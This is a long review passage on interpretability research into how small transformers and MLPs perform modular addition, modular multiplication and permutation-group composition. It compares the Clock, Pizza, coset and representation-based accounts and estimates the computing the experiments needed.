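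Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm. Typical Pizza networks score between 0 and 0.4, and typical Clock networks between 0.4 and 1.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
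|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When one circle was isolated at a time, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention between these two extremes. They define an attention rate α and replace each head's attention matrix M with

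αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network keeps its learned attention, and at α = 0 its attention is constant. (*Modular addition without black-boxes* states these endpoints the other way round.)

At a width of 128, networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock, with a clear transition. In runs with widths from 32 to 512, the transition to the Clock came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. The researchers suggest that added width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, which still assigns a single number to each position.

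The boundary between the two types is a tendency with exceptions. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports finding, after several tries, a Pizza network with fully learned attention at a width of 1,024. Some networks fell between the two types, possibly because they used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. One network that ended up with the Clock showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, but the pattern later faded.

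### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The account of step 3 of the Pizza algorithm has the same gap as the 2023 analysis of the mainline model. Zhong and colleagues established what the neurons produce by running every input through them, but did not explain how the neurons compute it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (December 2024) explains this for constant-attention transformers trained on addition modulo 59.

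Their main example has 512 neurons and four key frequencies, 12, 18, 21 and 22. Most neurons use a single frequency for both input and output. If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its output wave has a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, each neuron therefore contributes

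ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c, multiplied by a weight of its own. Suppose we plot this expression as a curve, with φ along the horizontal axis. Each neuron is then a rectangle. Its phase says where it stands, its weight gives its width, and the height of the curve at that phase gives its height. Adding up the neurons adds up the rectangles, which is a standard way to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area is

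∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π. This is the wave that the readout needs. One formula per frequency replaces a list of what each of several hundred neurons does.

The researchers judge an explanation by how much work it saves in proving what the network does. Without one, the only proof is to run the MLP on all 3,481 pairs. The integral let them bound the error for every pair at once. The relevant part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so it can't change much between one neuron's phase and the next. They added up the largest possible errors, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. This takes time proportional to the number of weights, rather than the number of weights times the number of inputs.

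The resulting bounds range from 0.48 to 0.70 of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency. A bound of 1 would be worthless, because guessing that the integral is zero would do as well. The actual errors, measured by brute force, are between 0.03 and 0.05, so the proof overstates them more than tenfold. The researchers attribute the gap to errors that partly cancel between neighbouring rectangles, an effect they could not calculate efficiently.

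The account doesn't fit every network equally well. Of 151 models trained with different random seeds, 100 had the same main frequency for reading and writing in every neuron. Among those 100, the phases doubled reliably at all key frequencies in 78 models and were roughly evenly spread in 54. The errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the key frequencies, counted separately for each of the 100 models.

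They also found that although their main network averages like a Pizza, the Clock formula fits its logits better, explaining 98% of the variance compared with the Pizza formula's 86%. The reason is a second, weaker wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which has the same form as the contribution of Zhong and colleagues' accompanying circles. Zhong and colleagues removed those circles when they isolated the main ones, which would explain why they saw a much purer Pizza pattern.

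### From angles to sets of numbers

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the original theorem, if n is a product of parts and no two parts share a common factor, a number's remainders on division by each part determine its value modulo n.

The sum 5 + 5 modulo 6 can be found using the factors of 6, which are 3 and 2. The ordinary sum, 10, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is in the set {1, 4}. It leaves no remainder when divided by 2, so the answer is also in {0, 2, 4}. Only 4 is in both sets. Sets like these are called cosets, and waves can represent them. Modulo 6, a wave with frequency 2 has the same value at 1 and 4, so a neuron with that frequency can respond to {1, 4} as a group.

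A prime modulus can't be split up like this. But a wave with frequency k still has high values at some numbers and low values at others, and McCracken and colleagues use this to define an approximate coset. They first find the step d for which k times d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. An approximate coset around c consists of c and the numbers within a few steps of size d in either direction.

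The earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, shows how this works. At frequency 1 the step is 1, and the numbers within one step of 2 are {1, 2, 3}. At frequency 2 the step is 4, because 2 × 4 is 8, which is 1 modulo 7, and the numbers within one step of 2 are {5, 2, 6}. These are the candidates with positive scores at each frequency, and only 2 is in both sets. The network adds up scores rather than literally intersecting sets, and the right answer is the one that scores well at every frequency.

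They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, the right answer should lead by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, this becomes m > ln n, where ln n is 4.7 for n = 113 and 4.1 for n = 59. The mainline model's five frequencies fit, as do the three to five in most of the 151 constant-attention models. But the proof is heuristic, and McCracken and colleagues note that other choices of ρ and δ change the number considerably.

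Their experiments cover far more networks than the earlier studies:

- They trained MLPs on moduli up to 4,999 and transformers, with constant and with learned attention, on moduli up to 4,013. In each case, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n.
- For MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over large parts of a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks at each setting.
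- In the first layer, a wave in a plus a wave in b was enough for a good fit. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.
- Modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, the networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

The last result is the most specific support for the comparison with the theorem, but the support is only partial. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus allowed it. Instead, many networks learned one frequency of the exact kind alongside others that were not exact, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike.

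### One algorithm or several?

The logarithmic growth is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than it looks. The estimate assumes the logits are sums of cosines in a + b − c, which is how the Clock algorithm scores its answers. Any network that scores answers this way needs about that many frequencies, however it computes the sum of a and b.

The definition of an approximate coset is also very broad. It sets no useful limit on the number of steps, so a set that includes every number would qualify. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies their theorem, so in practice, saying that neurons respond to approximate cosets adds little to saying that their responses are sinusoidal. Two networks that both use sinusoidal responses could add through different internal computations without contradicting the account, though a network that added without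 such responses would contradict it.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim that is easier to test. They argue that Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing in their first layer and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise in practice. The follow-up shares several authors with the earlier paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper's claim.

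They examined the inputs to the neurons of a given frequency, before ReLU. If a network averages the points for a and b, each input can be described by two numbers, the coordinates of the midpoint, and the possible inputs fill a disc. If it keeps the two points separate, each input takes four numbers, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In the trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance for the frequency plotted, and the inputs formed a disc, as in the Pizza network. Across 703 trained networks, those with constant attention and those with learned attention also had nearly identical distributions of phases.

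This test is more informative than the theorem about cosets because its result can differ between networks. MLPs that received the embeddings of a and b side by side, instead of added, produced a torus. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that such networks behaved very differently from the others and had very high distance irrelevance. The torus explains why, since a network that keeps the two points separate has no trouble with opposite pairs.

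Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go too far when they say the Clock doesn't occur. Their proof rules out products by assuming that each first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, and their experiments use only the modulus 59. In the mainline model, attention supplies products at two of the five key frequencies, while the neurons do the multiplication at the other three, much as in a Pizza network. The mainline model therefore seems to be a mixture, and the name "Clock" describes its logits more accurately than its internal computation.

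It is also unclear how many networks each of these accounts covers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the two-dimensional circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. McCracken and colleagues say the odd shapes appear when a plot pairs two components with different frequencies. That explains the plots, but it doesn't obviously explain the failed tests, because Zhong and colleagues' measure scores each component separately, so two pure waves of different frequencies would get a perfect score.

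On this evidence, McCracken and colleagues have mostly described the same diversity at a coarser level. They present their procedure as a template that leaves the details open, so they don't claim that networks agree on every step. The coarse description helps predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will learn. To predict which sums the network will get wrong if someone removes a circle, a researcher still needs to know whether the network averages a and b, multiplies them or keeps them apart.

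## Do the methods work for multiplication and for permutations?

Waves suit addition modulo p because adding a fixed number moves every number the same distance around a circle. Permutations don't fit on a circle, since doing permutation A and then B can give a different result from doing B and then A. But both tasks involve groups. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. One element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Researchers extended the analysis of addition to other groups by replacing waves with matrices.

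### Permutations as matrices

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. To see how this works for three objects, put them at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with place 1 at an angle of 0 degrees, place 2 at 120 and place 3 at 240. Swapping two objects then amounts to flipping the triangle over. With the rows of each matrix separated by a semicolon, two of the swaps are

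swap places 2 and 3: (1, 0; 0, −1)

swap places 1 and 2: (−½, √3/2; √3/2, ½).

If we make the first swap and then the second, the object in place 1 moves to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Multiplying the matrices, with the later swap on the left, gives (−½, −√3/2; √3/2, −½), a rotation by 120 degrees. The opposite order gives a rotation by 240 degrees.

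The same six permutations have a smaller representation, the sign, which assigns 1 to those made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The triangle matrices are faithful, meaning they distinguish all six permutations, while the sign only separates them into two halves. Both are irreducible, meaning they can't be split into smaller representations. Irreducible representations take the place of the frequencies in modular addition, where each frequency maps the numbers to rotations.

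### An algorithm for any finite group

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks combine group elements a and b in three steps. In the paper, ρ(a) is the matrix of a.

1. The embeddings turn a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The readout scores each candidate c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

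The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. In the triangle example, the right answer scores 2, the three swaps score 0, and the other two candidates score −1. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock algorithm's score, so the Clock is a special case.

The researchers tested the proposal on S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, using a network with 128 ReLU neurons, no attention and a separate embedding for each input. The trained network used two representations, the sign and the standard representation, a set of 4 × 4 matrices that is the five-object version of the triangle. The traces of these representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers deleted the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs, loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. When they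 replaced the neurons with the exact matrix entries, loss fell by 70%.

The evidence for the multiplication step was weaker. In the neurons that handle the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and most of the rest depended on a or b alone. The researchers could read the product from the neurons, but they didn't work out from the weights how the neurons produced it. The analysis of the mainline model hadn't worked this out either.

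### A mixed result on universality

Chughtai and colleagues wanted to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds, what researchers learn from one small network should apply to others. They distinguished a strong form, in which similarly trained networks learn the same circuits, from a weak form, in which the circuits follow common principles but which ones each network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

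They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five objects (S5) and of six (S6), and the even permutations of five objects. In every case, a few representations explained nearly all the variance in the embeddings, which supports the weak form.

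The strong form failed across 50 networks trained on S5. Most often they learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned more, and some learned ones with larger matrices. Networks trained on addition also vary, learning different frequencies in different runs. Matrix size didn't explain which representations the networks learned, because S5 has a second 4 × 4 representation, the standard one multiplied by the sign, and networks learned it much less often than the standard one.

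Their claim that all the networks use the algorithm also fits some groups better than others. For MLPs on S5, keeping only the part of the logits that the algorithm predicts lowered the average loss. For transformers on addition modulo 118, doing the same raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26, so the rest of the logits mattered.

### Finding the answer by elimination

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup for S5 and S6 in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to where a permutation sends individual objects.

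Suppose the question is whether two permutations, one after the other, move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves that object to some intermediate place. The second takes the object from some particular place to place 1. The answer is yes only if those two places are the same, and a neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
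| Added if the first permutation moves the object from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if the second permutation moves the object from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when the places match. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the mismatches that produce them. If either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. Five objects give 25 pairs of starting and ending places, and checking all of them identifies the permutation.

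Each row of the table divides the 120 permutations into five sets of 24. These sets are cosets of a subgroup, here the permutations that leave one place unchanged. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, then searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron's inputs. Most neurons had almost exactly one value per coset. Removing the neurons that failed a loose version of this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

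They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which does the work of both neurons. Average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

### Why the logits couldn't settle it

Stander and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits an explanation based on cosets equally well. In the standard representation, the trace for a candidate c equals the number of places where c and the right answer agree, minus one. In the triangle example, the right answer agrees with itself in three places and scores 2, each swap agrees with it in one place and scores 0, and the other two candidates agree with it nowhere and score −1. A network that counts matching places would therefore produce the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices.

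The neurons give better evidence. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication in them, except for the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s. The output weights of neurons responding to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both earlier teams found real properties of the neurons but missed how the neurons work together. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but results consistent with it are only weak evidence for it.

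Their own account starts from a set of vectors that the representation's matrices merely rearrange. For three objects, these are the corners of the triangle. For the standard representation of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors u and v in the set, and together these neurons give candidate c the score

−Σ (u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v) × ReLU(s · (u − v)),

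where s is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. For the right answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ changes nothing, so the first factor is simply u · v. The second factor is zero when u and v are the same, which leaves only pairs of different vectors. These point away from each other, so u · v is negative and the minus sign turns it into a positive contribution. A wrong answer moves some v onto its partner u, which makes that product positive and counts against the candidate.

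This formula accounts for both earlier findings. Each neuron's input weights come from one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any weights with both properties must come from a set of this kind. They can also explain why networks learn one 4 × 4 representation of S5 more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

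### Accuracy bounds that a program can check

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealized network. The lead is the same for every input pair, so one pair is enough.
3. Bound how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
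4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

The result holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only lowers the bound. A record of the program's run can also be converted into a formal proof.

Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 networks trained on S5. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Inspection showed that 45 networks departed from the formula, for instance because s varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. A similar program based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues caution that a cleverer translation of the coset account might do better.

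The time saved is trivial on a table this small, so the bounds are more useful for exposing gaps in the explanation. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, and without the bounds it would have been easy to conclude that the formula explained every network.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the separate question of whether training leads to irreducible representations for every finite group. Its analysis uses the complete table as training data, so there are no unseen examples and no delayed generalization to explain.

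### Multiplication in a different order

Multiplication modulo a prime p should be easier than permutations, because for nonzero numbers it is addition modulo p−1 with the symbols renamed. But in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained transformers on multiplication modulo 97 and found that the embeddings used every frequency about equally, with more cosine than sine. They didn't attempt a full interpretation.

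The renaming explains the crowded spectrum. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and the exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. The table lists the numbers in order of exponent, with a cosine wave that completes one cycle over the six exponents.

| Exponent e | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3ᵉ modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| cos(2πe/6) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

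Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents (for 4 × 5, the exponents 4 and 5 add to 3 modulo 6, and the number with exponent 3 is 6). A network can therefore multiply with the Clock algorithm if its embedding contains waves in the exponent.

If the numbers are instead listed from 1 to 6, the values of the same wave are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which no longer look like a wave. A standard result in number theory is that, for any prime modulus, a cosine and sine pair in the exponent spreads equally over all the ordinary frequencies. A network that uses only a few waves in the exponent will therefore appear to use every ordinary frequency if the numbers are in the usual order.

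*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) confirmed this on a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, excluding zero, with the mainline model's design and training settings. Reordering the numbers by exponent raised the Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies from 0.07 to 0.58 and revealed four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). It also raised the number of neurons with more than 85% of their Fourier energy at a single frequency from 0 to 496 out of 512.

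Nguyen says that earlier researchers missed this because they used the ordinary Fourier transform. That is true of Furuta and colleagues, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which Nguyen also names, had already given a formula for multiplication weights based on the discrete logarithm and found that weights in trained MLPs were periodic once the weights were reordered. Nguyen showed the same thing in a ReLU transformer, and also showed how few frequencies it uses.

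The periodic patterns show that the network works with exponents, but they are weaker evidence that it combines them as the Clock does. Nguyen reports no ablations and no test that would distinguish the Clock from the Pizza algorithm. In follow-up runs, the pattern appeared at ten primes but in only about 80% of random seeds modulo 113, and Nguyen doesn't describe what the other networks did.

Furuta and colleagues found independent support by taking a transformer trained on one operation, freezing its attention and MLP, and training new embeddings and readouts for another. A frozen addition network helped with multiplication, and a frozen multiplication network helped with addition. Reusing only the embeddings hindered learning. We would expect these results if the two operations share a calculation and differ only in how they assign numbers to angles.

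The discrete logarithm also helps explain which polynomials networks can learn. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes that a network generalizes on any operation of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), which covers multiplication if g₁ and g₂ take logarithms and h undoes the logarithm. The paper's experiments show a clear difference between operations that fit the form and those that don't, but it offers no proof.

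Reordering works only for numbers that have inverses. Modulo 165, for example, multiplying by 55 always gives 0, 55 or 110, so 55 has no inverse. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) trains transformers on complete multiplication tables that include numbers without inverses, so group structure alone can't describe the whole task.

### Computing the result before training

Researchers had found all these representations by examining trained networks. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) claim that for group tasks they can calculate, before training starts, where the embeddings will end up, and that grokking is delayed because the network has to search for that location.

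They treat each coordinate of the embedding as a list with one value per group element, which for S5 means a point in 120 dimensions. Each irreducible representation occupies a fixed subspace of those dimensions. The projector onto it, the matrix that keeps only the part of a list lying in that subspace, is

P = (d/|G|) Σ χ(g)R(g),

where d is the size of the representation's matrices, |G| is the number of elements, χ(g) is the trace for element g, and R(g) is the matrix that rearranges the list when g multiplies every element. (This is the version for real traces.) All of this comes from the multiplication table. What they call the right subspace must contain the whole subspace of each chosen representation, and the chosen representations must together distinguish every element. For S5, the smallest ones have 16 dimensions, and there are two of them, one for each 4 × 4 representation.

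The researchers trained 20 ordinary networks on 40% of the S5 table. All had memorized it by step 390, but the median network reached 95% test accuracy only at step 64,050. When they confined the embeddings to a right subspace from the start, the median fell to 150 steps. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size couldn't fit the training data. Starting the embeddings closer to the right subspace, without confining them, also shortened the delay, while starting them closer to a random one made no difference.

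They also did the reverse, confining the embeddings to representations that can't distinguish every element. If these representations lump the elements in groups of n, accuracy on multiplication can't exceed 1/n. In Nguyen's network, for example, the frequencies 2, 8 and 56 are even, and even frequencies give a number and its negative the same values. Without frequency 47, the network's accuracy could be at most one half. Across 163 setups, the trained networks levelled off on average within 3% of the predicted ceiling. This confirms the calculation, but as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the delay is a search, since no network could do better with that information missing.

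The evidence for a search comes from timing. Rotating the embeddings of ordinary networks towards the right subspace at step 5,000 shortened the remaining delay by a median factor of 2.2 across five runs. But when the 20 untouched networks generalized, a median of only 54.5% of the squared size of their embeddings lay in that subspace. Eight of them never got beyond 58% and still generalized fully. Networks tend to move towards the right subspace, but they evidently don't have to move their embeddings fully into it to solve the task.

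The theory also predicts the final subspace less precisely than the claim suggests. For addition modulo 113, any one of the 56 frequencies distinguishes all the numbers, so the theory allows 56 smallest subspaces and doesn't predict which frequencies a network will use, or how many. On S5, all 20 networks favored the same one of the two candidates, and Jeong and colleagues don't know why. A plausible reason is the difference in neuron count, which Wu and colleagues put at 25 against 100. The method also requires a task with a known group structure that is visible in the input. Jeong and colleagues report that their projector works no better than a random one when an ordinary encoder processes the inputs first.

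## How much computing did the work need?

Training the mainline model takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that researchers count to measure computing. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most neural networks, does this in minutes, and an ordinary processor (CPU) takes a few hours. Checking a result takes more computing because it requires training many such networks.

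### An estimate for the mainline model

The description of the network by Nanda and colleagues is detailed enough to count its parameters.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Embedding (114 symbols × 128) | 14,592 |
| Positions (3 × 128) | 384 |
| Attention (four 128 × 128 matrices) | 65,536 |
| MLP (two 128 × 512 matrices, plus biases) | 131,712 |
| Unembedding (113 × 128) | 14,464 |
| **Total** | **226,688** |

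The network reads each sum as three tokens, one per symbol. For each token, the network multiplies by every weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. With 3,830 training sums and 40,000 passes through them, the total is

6 × 226,688 × 3 × 3,830 × 40,000 ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, which tracks computing in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly thirty billion times as much.

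The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter probably overestimates the computation here. It counts the embedding as a full matrix multiplication, although a program can look up the right column instead. It also counts the MLP and the unembedding at all three positions, although only the result at the equals sign matters. A program that skipped this unnecessary work would need about half as many operations.

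Running all 8,939 sums in the test set through the network once takes about three quarters as much computing as one training pass. Measuring test loss after every training pass therefore raises the total to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Measuring it every hundredth pass adds less than 1%.

On the other hand, most of the 40,000 passes come after cleanup, which ended at around epoch 14,000 in the mainline run. Training had used about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by then. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public replication with the same modulus and training settings, found that the embeddings stopped changing after about epoch 15,000, with 62% of the run still to go. Some of this waste is hard to avoid, because the researcher can't know in advance when a run will generalize.

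### Reported run times

Power and colleagues wrote in their original paper that others could quickly reproduce the experiments on a single GPU. Later work gives actual times.

| Run | Hardware | Epochs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 575-lab, addition modulo 113 | L4 GPU | 40,000 | About 21 minutes |
| 575-lab, addition modulo 113 | CPU | 40,000 | Roughly 3 hours |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, addition modulo 113 | Unnamed GPU | 25,000 | About 2 minutes |
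| Ootani, 11,856-parameter network | CPU | Up to 1,500 | 67 seconds |
| Ootani, 11,856-parameter network | High-end GPU | Up to 1,500 | 162 seconds |

The first three rows use the mainline model's design and are consistent with the estimate that such a run needs little computing. At the speed of an Nvidia L4, a data-centre GPU, the network in 575-lab's run passed 90% test accuracy after a little over five minutes. On the CPU, it would take about 45 minutes.

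The two GPU timings still differ by a factor of more than six per epoch. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a model card published with the trained network, doesn't name its GPU, so the chip may explain some of the gap. The card also gives the network about 2.5 million parameters, which can't be right because the layer sizes it lists add up to about 227,000.

Operation counts predict run times poorly at this scale. Nvidia rates the L4 at about 30 trillion operations per second in the usual 32-bit format. At full speed it would finish training and testing in well under a minute, so the 21-minute run used about 3% of its capacity. Starting each operation on a GPU takes a short, fixed time, and when the operations are tiny, this delay can be longer than the arithmetic.

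In the extreme case, Ootani's network was so small, and processed so few examples at a time (16), that a representative run took less than half as long on the CPU as on the GPU. The mainline setup gives the GPU more to do in parallel because each step covers all 3,830 training sums. A GPU therefore helps with the mainline model, but a faster or more expensive one may not help much.

Lowering numerical precision is a common way to save computing in larger networks, but it can make training unstable in these small ones. When Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss less precisely, many gradients rounded to zero, and a one-layer network developed bursts of instability called slingshots.

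### Where the costs add up

The million-step division run by Power and colleagues is the longest of the early experiments. It needed less computing than its length suggests because each step used only 512 examples. The network had about 400,000 parameters and each equation had five tokens, so the whole run took about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as training the mainline model. Their standard 100,000-step run took about as much computing as the mainline model. At the speeds of the two GPU replications, a million steps would take between 80 minutes and nine hours, although the replications used a different network and a different number of examples per step.

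Repeating runs added to the computing needed. Power and colleagues trained three networks for each of a dozen operations at each dataset size, which meant 36 runs per size. To plot how long generalization takes, they used seven seeds per point and raised the limit to 500,000 steps.

Nanda and colleagues' paper concentrates on one network, but its appendices report on at least 60. These include five main runs and 27 further networks that generalized, with different training sets, depths, moduli and forms of regularization. Others failed or showed no delay. Nine networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight, never grokked, for example. If every run had needed as much computing as the mainline model, 60 of them would have taken about 21 hours on an L4 or about a week on a CPU.

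The runs that fail often use the most computing. With 60% or more of the table modulo 113 as training data, networks generalized immediately, so the researchers could have stopped early. With 10% or 20%, the networks still hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs. Finding this out required the full run, and a longer one might have succeeded.

Sweeps over weight decay have the same problem, since weaker weight decay delays generalization. Nanda and colleagues report about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. These numbers contradict their statement that smaller values slow grokking. The first and last are probably swapped, in which case the run at 0.3 took the longest.

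The modulus matters even more, because the table grows with its square. At modulus 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 sums. The network also needs larger embeddings, so one pass takes about 17 times as much computation as a pass at modulus 113. Nanda and colleagues tried six values of weight decay at modulus 401, and the networks generalized immediately each time, without the delay that the researchers wanted to study. With 20% of the table the networks again generalized without a delay, and with 5% or 10% they only memorized.

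McCracken and colleagues trained transformers on much larger moduli, up to 4,013. A single pass through 30% of the table for modulus 4,013 would take about a sixth as much computing as the mainline model's entire training. They justify the wider search by noting that earlier studies focused on prime moduli and on representative networks from a few seeds.

The table shows how many networks some of the studies trained for the experiments described in earlier sections. The networks differ in size and task, so the counts don't directly measure how much computing each study needed.

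| Work | Networks | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | At least 60 | Seed, data, modulus, depth, regularization |
| *Modular addition without black-boxes* | 151 | Seed |
| Varma and colleagues, search for semi-grokking | 200 | Seed and dataset size |
| Stander and colleagues | 228 | Seed, on two permutation groups |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | 703 | Architecture, among other settings |
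| Ootani, two hardware comparisons | 800 runs | Seed, processor threads, CPU or GPU |
| Pearce and colleagues | Over 1,000 | Weight decay and other training settings |
| Lin and Wang, one example run | 3,310 retrained copies | Timing and size of a change in weight decay |

If each of the 703 networks in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' study had taken as much compute to train as the mainline model, the total would have been about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is ten days on one L4 at 575-lab's speed, or about a day and a half at the faster replication's speed. The estimate for GPT-4 is about 45 million times larger.

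Some of these large samples are necessary. Ootani calculates that with ten seeds, a measured success rate is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points in either direction. Halving that uncertainty takes about four times as many runs. On one task, none of the three seeds in a pilot succeeded, but three of ten did in a later test. He therefore used 300 seeds to test whether the number of processor threads changes the success rate, and trained each seed twice. At 67 seconds per run, those 600 runs would take about 11 hours one after another. The same test with the mainline model would take nearly nine days on an L4.

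The weights of one network take up less than a megabyte in 32-bit format, so 400 saved checkpoints take up about 360 megabytes. Measuring restricted loss requires running all 12,769 sums through each checkpoint, but doing this for all 400 adds only about 1% to the computation needed for training.

The ablations need little computing. Running every possible input through the finished network takes about as much computing as one training epoch, so a researcher can change a component and measure the effect on every input almost immediately. In a self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says that interpretability was "unusually easy" here because the model was small and the task clean.

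### Public notebooks and replications

Nanda and two of his four co-authors listed themselves on the paper as independent researchers. The team published its code as an annotated notebook for Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser, with instructions for downloading the saved checkpoints. A reader could repeat the ablations on the same network without training anything, then change them to test another explanation.

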